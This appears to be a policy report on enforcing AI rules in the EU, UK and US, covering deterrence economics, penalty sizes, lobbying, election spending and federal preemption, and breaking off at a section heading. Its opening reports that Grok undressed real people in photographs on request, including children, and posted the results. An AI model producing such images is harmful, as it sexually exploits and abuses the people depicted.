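Grok was already available to the public in late 2025 and early 2026, when people on X could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress that person. Grok often did so and posted the result publicly, including when the person was a child. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample.

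Regulators turned to laws on social networks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Britain's Online Safety Act, which the regulator Ofcom enforces, requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to stop users encountering it, and remove it quickly.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
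|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8 January | The Commission orders X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's public image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X says it has stopped Grok's account on X from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing |
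| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| February and March | Ofcom tests X and Grok using its own accounts and devices |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation to illegal content |

X made its main changes within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, but they did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website.

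Ofcom also found that users who had not proved they were adults could still see some pornography on X. X fixed this immediately, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom then set aside its inquiry into X's duties to protect children from harmful material, without deciding whether X had breached them. It is still examining how X handled illegal content, including sexual images of children. If Ofcom thinks X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and consider the company's reply before making a final decision.

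Under the British law, X's duties apply to images that Grok posts on X, because other users can see them, but generally not to the same images made privately in the separate Grok app. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service and could check only whether the service had proper age controls for pornography.

In the EU, enforcement depends largely on what X should have included in its risk assessments. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok, even though it was part of the platform. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so the law required X to assess it. The Commission had not ruled on this when she wrote on 3 December.

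The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 and accepted the company's proposed fixes in July 2026, as Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reported. That case did not concern the Grok images.

The EU has meanwhile added a more direct rule to the AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The AI Office can enforce the ban against Grok because xAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it.

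### Is enforcement too weak?

Before the AI Office gained its powers, SaferAI and other groups urged the Commission to use them early. Touzet said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months after gaining its powers, the office had used only the mildest of them. Uuk reports that in an open letter in November, The Future Society and two other non-profits urged it to proceed to evaluations, market removal and fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

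The Commission can defend its pace by arguing that a rushed decision may not survive an appeal. Italy's fine against OpenAI was overturned on jurisdictional grounds alone. Ofcom (2026) similarly defends its own pace, saying that a fair process ensures that its decisions stand.

This is a good answer for a new office that has had four months. It is less convincing for the Grok case, where the Commission has had more than ten months and the kind of material involved is plainly illegal. Vergnolle asks what regulators will manage against disinformation or addictive design if they cannot act effectively here.

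American pressure may add to the delay. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. The fine shows that the Commission is willing to penalize American companies, but each new case now risks further conflict with the US government.

X's quick changes in January suggest that an investigation can influence a company long before any penalty. However, X also faced public outrage and scrutiny in several other countries, so European regulators deserve only part of the credit.

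### Are the rules too vague or too costly?

Parts of the Code are unclear, even according to a study published by the European Commission. The Code tells developers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), analyses what this means in law and gives a detailed checklist for putting it into practice. It appeared in October 2026, more than a year after companies began signing the Code. The Commission has also issued guidelines and templates and set up a help desk.

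A promise to have independent experts evaluate models also means little until someone decides who qualifies. The AI Office has held a workshop on that question, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The complaint about cost is weaker for the largest developers. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to document and test it, and a careful company would do much of that anyway. Smaller companies have a better case, since a legal team costs about the same however many customers the company has. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause important parts of the Act for two years. Mistral signed the Code soon afterwards.

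The Act already spares small companies some of this burden. Few train models large enough for the upper tier. A company that adapts someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The 2026 amendments, which also postponed other parts of the Act, extended some relief to companies just above the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business.

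Meta's two complaints are hard to resolve together. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty in the Code by adding detail, but Meta could then object that the detail goes beyond what the Act requires.

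## Are the penalties large enough to secure compliance?

Some penalties are large enough on paper. The AI Act's maximum fine could cost one of the largest developers more than a billion dollars, and copyright damages can be even higher. But California's SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation at roughly ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue. However large the maximum is, a company may be unlikely to pay it, and may have reasons to comply other than fines.

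### Becker's model of deterrence

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a paper the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968, treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People do it when they expect to gain more than they could by using their time and money in other ways. Becker writes the expected value of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U measures how much the offender values a given sum. If a company cares only about its average profit, the expression simplifies to Y − p × f. Let g be the extra profit from breaking the rule instead of obeying it. The company then has a financial reason to comply when

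p × f > g

For an AI developer, p is the chance that someone notices the breach, proves it and collects the penalty. The gain from the breach, g, is usually much smaller than the model's revenue, because the company could have earned most of that revenue lawfully.

Suppose a developer can release a model a month early by skipping a required safety test, and the extra month is worth $40 million in profit. There is a 50% chance that anyone notices the violation, a 50% chance that the regulator can then prove it, and an 80% chance that the regulator can then collect the penalty. Together, these give a 20% chance that the developer pays. If the penalty is $100 million, the expected penalty is $20 million, so the developer comes out $20 million ahead on average by skipping the test. To deter the developer, the regulator would have to raise the chance of payment above 40% or the penalty above $200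 million.

Raising the chance of a fine deters a company as much as raising its size by the same proportion only if the company is indifferent to risk. A cautious company would fear a rare but ruinous fine more than a frequent small one. Becker noted that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which in his model implies that offenders like risk. A startup might like risk too, since its investors are often betting on a small chance of enormous success and the company cannot lose more than it owns.

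Investigators cost money, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few heavily. This argument offers some defence of the AI Act, which gives a small enforcement staff the power to impose large fines, but none of SB 53, which combines a low maximum fine with little means of detecting breaches.

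### How the maximum penalties compare with revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Companies usually calculate annualised revenue by scaling up revenue from a shorter period, such as a month, to a full year. OpenAI would not say how it calculates its figure, so the comparison below is approximate.

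| Law | Maximum | Share of $50 billion | What it would take to reach $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | 1,500 violations |
| AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% | One fine |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 0.000005% | 600,000 violations |
| US copyright law, if wilful | $150,000 per work | 0.0003% | 10,000 works |

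SB 53's maximum penalty would not deter the developer in the worked example even if California were certain to catch it. Legislators cut the proposed maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, those maximums would be $50 million and $150 million.

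According to the copy of SB 53 in AGORA, the law's penalty clause also covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers have reporting duties too, but the clause sets no penalty for failing to meet them.

The maximum fine under the AI Act rises with a company's turnover, but with a delay, because the Commission calculates it from the preceding financial year (European Commission, *Article 101*). Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). For a company growing that fast, the maximum fine could be a small fraction of current revenue.

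However, comparing a fine with revenue can understate its effect. Anthropic's profit for those six months was $1.6 billion before deducting stock-based pay and some charitable contributions. A fine of 3% of its revenue for the period would have taken nearly a third of that profit.

The Commission must also show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. If the developer appeals, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

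### How counting violations changes the total

SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises five tests before each release, and the developer skips all five for three models. A court might count one failure to follow the framework, three deficient releases or fifteen missed tests. The maximum penalty would be $1 million, $3 million or $15 million.

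The range is much wider under the Unfair Competition Law. If a million Californians read one misleading safety claim by a developer, the maximum penalty is $2,500 when the court counts claims and $2.5 billion when it counts readers. Judges can set a lower amount per violation, but the total can still be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual communications and charged $1,250 for each, under the Unfair Competition Law and a similar law on false advertising. Bonta's suit could therefore cost OpenAI a lot if he proves that the company deceived its customers.

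Courts award statutory damages for each copyrighted work infringed, so copying one novel a thousand times during training leads to a single award. Developers face huge claims because they copy so many different works, which is why Anthropic could regard $1.5 billion as an acceptable price for settling authors' piracy claims.

### Penalties other than fines

A court order to stop selling a product can cost a company more than any fine. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $137 million a day, so the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would equal about eleven days' sales. If a fifth of that revenue came from the EU (a share assumed for illustration), withdrawing its models there would cost OpenAI more in sales than the fine after about 55 days. The lost profit would be smaller, because the company would also spend less on computing. Even an order to fix a testing environment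 before the next training run could delay a release by weeks.

Regulators can also order a company to delete data or models. In 2021 the FTC reached a settlement that required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. Unlike a fine, deletion takes away what the company built by breaking the law. Frontier models are expensive to build, so the threat is serious. But the size of the loss also makes a judge less likely to order deletion when only a small part of the training data was unlawful.

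Disgorgement, the surrender of profits from a breach, does not fully remove the incentive to break the rules, because some offenders escape. If the developer in the worked example had a 20% chance of having to hand back its $40 million, it would still expect to keep $32 million on average. Disgorgement deters a company only if detection is nearly certain or another penalty is added.

Personal liability affects executives who might treat a corporate fine as a business expense. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) quotes the technology investor Yishan Wong as saying that officers of a startup that breaks a fairly minor law "bear little personal risk besides opportunity cost". Florida's attempt to hold Altman personally liable would change that if it succeeded. But a company can often pay its executives' fines and legal bills, so a ban on running a company would probably worry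 executives more.

### Does the model explain what developers do?

European regulators have little chance of collecting their fines from Clearview AI, so raising the fines tenfold would do little to make the company comply.

Becker's model explains safety frameworks less well, at least if f means only legal penalties. Companies published them when doing so was still almost entirely voluntary. Meta delayed training on Europeans' posts by about a year without paying a fine. These companies also had customers, employees and future regulators to think about. The model can include those concerns in f, but it then becomes hard to test, because almost any act of compliance can be attributed to some unmeasured concern.

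Companies also break rules because the law is uncertain. Meta copied books on the theory that training was fair use, and it won against the thirteen authors who sued. A larger penalty would not have made the law clearer, though it might have led Meta to buy more licences or give up copying that turned out to be lawful. If uncertainty is the main problem, a clear appellate ruling should change developers' behaviour even without higher damages.

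Companies sometimes face conflicting rules. In May 2025 a judge in *The New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy obligations. True conflicts are rarer than companies suggest, because a company can usually satisfy two laws by following the stricter one. SB 53 is written to avoid some conflicts. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and it allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard on reporting incidents.

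Competition between developers raises the gain from breaking a rule. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), concludes that Anthropic will not slow its development alone and believes it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve itself. This describes a strategy and is not evidence that Anthropic breaks any law, but the same pressure would make a mandatory delay more expensive. Suppose $30 million of the $40 million gain in the worked example comes from customers who would go to rivals that skip the test. If the regulator makes every developer run the test, the gain from cheating falls to $10 million for a developer whose cheating would win it no extra customers, and an expected penalty of $20 million is enough. Fining one company while its rivals continue to skip the test is much less effective.

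### Growing too big to ban

Becker's formula takes the law as fixed, but a company may break a rule because it expects to get the rule changed. Barry and Pollman use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for entering a business that depends on a change in the law and planning from the start to change it. Their main example is the taxi company Uber. When regulators in San Francisco, its first city, ordered it to stop, it reportedly ignored them, and in France it repeatedly paid its drivers' fines. It also cut fares, sometimes so far that it was in effect paying people to ride, partly to gain too many customers for politicians to ban it.

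When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a rule that Uber opposed, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app. Users who pressed it saw a 25-minute wait for a car and a link to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and Uber won, at least for a time. Barry and Pollman point out that a credible promise not to enforce the law is as useful to a company in this position as a repeal by the legislature.

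By growing, the company makes p and f in the formula smaller. A fine based on last year's profits may then be far too low, because the company compares it with the value of permanently changing the rule.

AI developers fit this description only in part. They copied books before the courts had decided whether this was legal, and it is harder to imagine a judge ordering the leading chatbots offline now that they have a billion users. But developers mostly argue that existing copyright law already allows training, while Uber's business conflicted with taxi rules that clearly existed. Popularity also did not protect ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, when OpenAI had to make changes before the regulator lifted its block. The description fits safety law least well, since publishing a framework requires little of a developer and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

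There is a case for tolerating some of this behaviour. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), an article in a University of Chicago law journal, argues that critics overlook the opportunities such lawbreaking creates for democratic feedback. A city may learn from Uber that its taxi rules protect drivers at passengers' expense. However, the feedback comes mainly from customers, and an author whose book is in a training set or a person whose photograph is in a facial recognition database has no similar way to give it.

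### The case against heavier penalties

Becker did not think society should try to prevent every offence. Enforcement is expensive, and some prohibited acts do more good than harm. If a penalty is far larger than the damage it is meant to prevent, companies may avoid useful activities that come close to breaking the law.

After the US government intervened against Anthropic in June 2026, the technology analyst David Linthicum warned of a "chilling effect" on research (Fortune, 2026). He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order. His concern was unpredictable orders, so it applies less to large fines for breaking a clear rule.

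Heavier penalties could also make companies less candid. If California raised SB 53's maximum penalty to $1 billion and changed nothing else, developers would have even more reason to keep their frameworks vague. To prevent this, the state would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks at the same time. It could also punish concealing an incident much more severely than having one, so that reporting remained the safer choice.

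Heavy fines might benefit large companies, which can afford better legal advice and survive a fine that would bankrupt a competitor. The AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies to any developer with turnover below €500 million. A startup with turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined 75% of that, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. SB 53 avoids this problem by penalising only large developers.

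### Starting gently and escalating

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator that always punishes will antagonise companies that were willing to comply, while unwilling companies will exploit one that only persuades. They therefore recommended that regulators start with persuasion and move to warnings, fines and eventually the loss of a licence if a company keeps resisting. They drew this as a pyramid, with most cases settled at the bottom, partly because companies know that the regulator can impose harsher penalties.

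The AI Office has nearly this range of options, from a request for information to removal from the market. California's Attorney General has fewer. He can ask a company to change its behaviour, but if it refuses, SB 53 only lets him sue for a modest penalty.

Ayres and Braithwaite also supported letting companies write their own rules, which the state would then enforce. In their version, a regulator must first approve the rules, which SB 53 does not require.

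Escalation works best when a regulator deals with the same company repeatedly and can see how it responds, but badly if the first serious breach is a catastrophe. A regulator of frontier models would therefore have to escalate over smaller failures, such as a missed test or a late incident report, and would need enough access to the developer to discover them.

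## How do developers influence the laws that bind them?

Developers lobby officials, suggest wording for bills, pay for election campaigns and sue. California and New York dropped the strongest parts of their bills on frontier models after companies objected, but both states still passed laws, and Congress has not overridden them. Developers disagree about how strict the rules should be. Anthropic funds a campaign for stricter rules, while OpenAI's president funds one for lighter rules.

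### What developers spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives these totals for April to June 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million |
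| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology company. Its lobbyists also work on subjects such as children's safety online, so only part of that money went to lobbying on AI rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI began lobbying later and are quickly increasing their spending. Both spent more on lobbying in the first quarter than in any previous quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that the two companies and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Early in the year, these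 three companies, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had 307 lobbyists working for them, according to Fortune (2026), or more than one for every two members of Congress.

These are small sums for the companies. At its November revenue rate, OpenAI would take about 13 minutes to bring in what it spent on lobbying in the second quarter. But the federal totals exclude lobbying of state governments and donations to political groups.

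The filings also reveal little about what a company wants. Anthropic's second-quarter filing, *Lobbying Report* (2026), lists bills on chip exports, military AI, children's safety and jobs. It names the departments the lobbyists contacted but does not record whether Anthropic supported or opposed any of the bills.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, says that OpenAI backed the order and worked with the White House on it.

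### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's laws show more clearly how a bill changes under pressure, because the state publishes each version. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill.

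OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, including ones to remove a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Senator Wiener accepted many of these changes, which weakened the bill. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but said its rules should rest on more evidence about what AI systems can do. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations and focused the bill on transparency. Both the industry's opposition and the experts' advice therefore contributed to the move away from SB 1047's stronger controls.

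Trade groups let companies oppose a bill without being named themselves. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Three advocacy groups, including Encode, sponsored the bill.

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He argued that federal agencies could run tests requiring sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacked. He also warned that Chinese developers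 would ignore state laws and benefit from the burden on their American competitors.

Lehane was right about expertise, but his proposal would have made compliance very easy. A company can sign a code and then fail to follow it, and in August 2025 the European Commission could not fine anyone for another year. A federal agreement might cover only tests related to national security. California adopted the idea only for incident reports.

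Legislators made larger changes between July and September. The committee's July version, including the amendments it proposed, differed from the law that Newsom signed in several ways:

| | Committee's version, July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which a company counts as a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the company's website | Summary sent to the state |
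| Loss of control that a developer must report | Any that causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Any that causes death or injury |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |

Most of these changes favoured developers, though the last one made the law stricter. The change to loss of control mattered within a year, when California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody. Under the July wording, damage to property would have been enough to require a report. OpenAI could have disputed whether Hugging Face suffered such damage, but it would have been much harder to argue that the law did not cover the incident.

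Winshell reported that legislators narrowed this duty after industry lobbying. Most lobbying conversations are private, so outsiders can rarely tell which company asked for which wording. OpenAI's letter is unusual because it makes a specific request and is signed by an executive.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have banned releasing frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology trade groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She signed it in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

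New York kept one stricter rule, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Hochul's deal also created a state office to oversee developers. She could use California's law, SB 53, as a ready-made compromise, and companies that had accepted that law would have found it awkward to call a near copy unworkable.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Developers can also ask a judge to strike a law down, as xAI has done with California's training-data law. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plan to restructure, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Its critics regard this as an attempt to silence them.

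A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53. Calvin said it demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project also received a subpoena, although its founder said the group had played no part in Musk's suit against OpenAI.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with the groups. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so OpenAI had some reason to ask who funded it. Calvin said Encode took no money from Musk. Kwon's explanation does not account well for the demand for messages about SB 53, since Musk's suit concerned OpenAI's corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

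A subpoena can burden a small group even if it has nothing to hide. The group has to hire lawyers and search its files, and people may hesitate to talk to it if OpenAI could later read their messages. OpenAI may not have intended that effect, but a company with its resources could have foreseen it.

### Two networks of super PACs

In the 2026 midterms, AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. They gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the election, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, argues that companies tend to get the policies they pay for while the public's concerns get lower priority.

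Most of the election spending came from two rival networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and others |
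| Parties supported | Both | Both |

Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and another $20 million in July. Press reports disagree about what the money could pay for. Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026) describes the recipient as a super PAC. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Such a condition has limited practical effect if the gift frees other donors' money for campaigning. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

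Sledge used federal records to calculate that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it, or 42%, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future had named him as its first target in November 2025, while the bill was still awaiting Hochul's signature.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, a partial victory for Leading the Future, which had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. But *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First had spent about $15 million on Bores's side. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Legislators could therefore learn little from the result about whether supporting regulation was politically dangerous.

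### What the November results can tell us

By the autumn both networks had become more cautious. A week before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On election day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan.

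Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) similarly found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on competitive races backed losers. She also explained that a super PAC can still advertise an impressive record by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win, which raises its success rate without changing any outcomes.

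For a related reason, the defeats are weak evidence about the effect of money. A group may spend most where its candidate is in trouble, and it would then lose many expensive races even if its advertisements helped. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost, which suggests that the candidates' party mattered more than their views on AI. Nobody can observe how many votes Graham would have received without the $4.8 million.

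Election spending can also influence politicians who never face it. A member of Congress who watched the fight over Bores might avoid writing an AI bill, or ask for a company's approval first. White thinks the defeats have reduced the fear that gave crypto groups much of their influence in Congress. The same may be true of AI groups, although Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

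The AI industry is spending heavily both for and against regulation, so its total spending is a poor measure of how far it will sway Congress in either direction. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's $40 million in support of regulation shows that this is wrong.

### The campaign for federal preemption

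Leading the Future's main goal is federal preemption of state AI laws. Its allies in Washington have tried several routes.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) and failed again.

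President Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to consider withholding broadband funds from states whose laws the administration found burdensome. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

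That argument relied on the Constitution, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit, contends that no president or agency can do so and has contested every federal attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A federal agency's regulation can sometimes displace state law, but only if Congress has authorized the agency to make it. The administration can still pressure states by suing them and threatening their funding.

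Two drafts from 2026 would have Congress override state laws and create federal duties in their place. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's training-data law and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

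In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a tougher bargain. Developers would have a duty of care to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar led the talks. They had not published the bill's text.

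The midterms changed the bargaining over AI regulation. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress favor heavy regulation, and that some want to ban certain kinds of AI development. But their bills would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the result will be light rules aimed at a few core concerns. Congress could also pass nothing, because each side can block the other. Supporters of preemption normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and supporters of strict safety duties need the agreement of a president who prefers light regulation.

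### One national rule or many state ones?

A national rule would let a company that sells the same model in every state file one set of reports and satisfy one regulator. Small companies would benefit most, since they have fewer lawyers. There is also a democratic argument, which developers seldom make, that Californian legislators are in effect setting policy for people in Ohio who cannot vote them out.

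Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and has not. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the existing minimum protections into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. Carson also co-founded Public First, so he has a stake in the campaign. Steinhauser accepts the idea of a national standard but thinks it should protect people at least as much as the laws it replaces.

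The House draft would meet his condition in at least one respect, because it would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day. A 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. However, if the draft became law and had a gap like the one that left the Hugging Face break-in outside SB 53's scope, states would have to wait three years to fill it.

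The complaint that state laws conflict is weakest for the laws the House draft would displace. California and New York have nearly identical rules for frontier developers, and a company can satisfy both by reporting incidents within 72 hours. States differ much more on how businesses may use AI in hiring or offer chatbots to children, but the draft would leave those laws in place. Congress could reasonably copy the rules on which the states already agree and let states add to them.

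### Europe's Digital Omnibus

European companies and governments have also sought relief from AI rules. The Digital Omnibus is a package of changes to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The part on the AI Act became law in 2026:

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
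| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking the output of existing generative AI systems as artificial | August 2026 | December 2026 |

The 40 or more European companies that asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause got a delay of 12 to 16 months for the high-risk rules. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose report on Europe's economy had shaped the Commission's plans, also called for a pause on those rules in September 2025. The American government and large American technology companies had criticised the EU's digital laws as well.

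The Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. That was true, and enforcing a rule that nobody could interpret would have served the public badly. But a delay also gives companies more time to lobby for permanent changes.

These amendments left frontier developers' duties for general-purpose models in place and added the ban on AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented. Developers had more to gain from the Commission's separate proposal to make it easier to train AI on personal data under the GDPR. More than 120 civil society groups attacked the wider package as a rollback of digital rights.

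### Is this regulatory capture?

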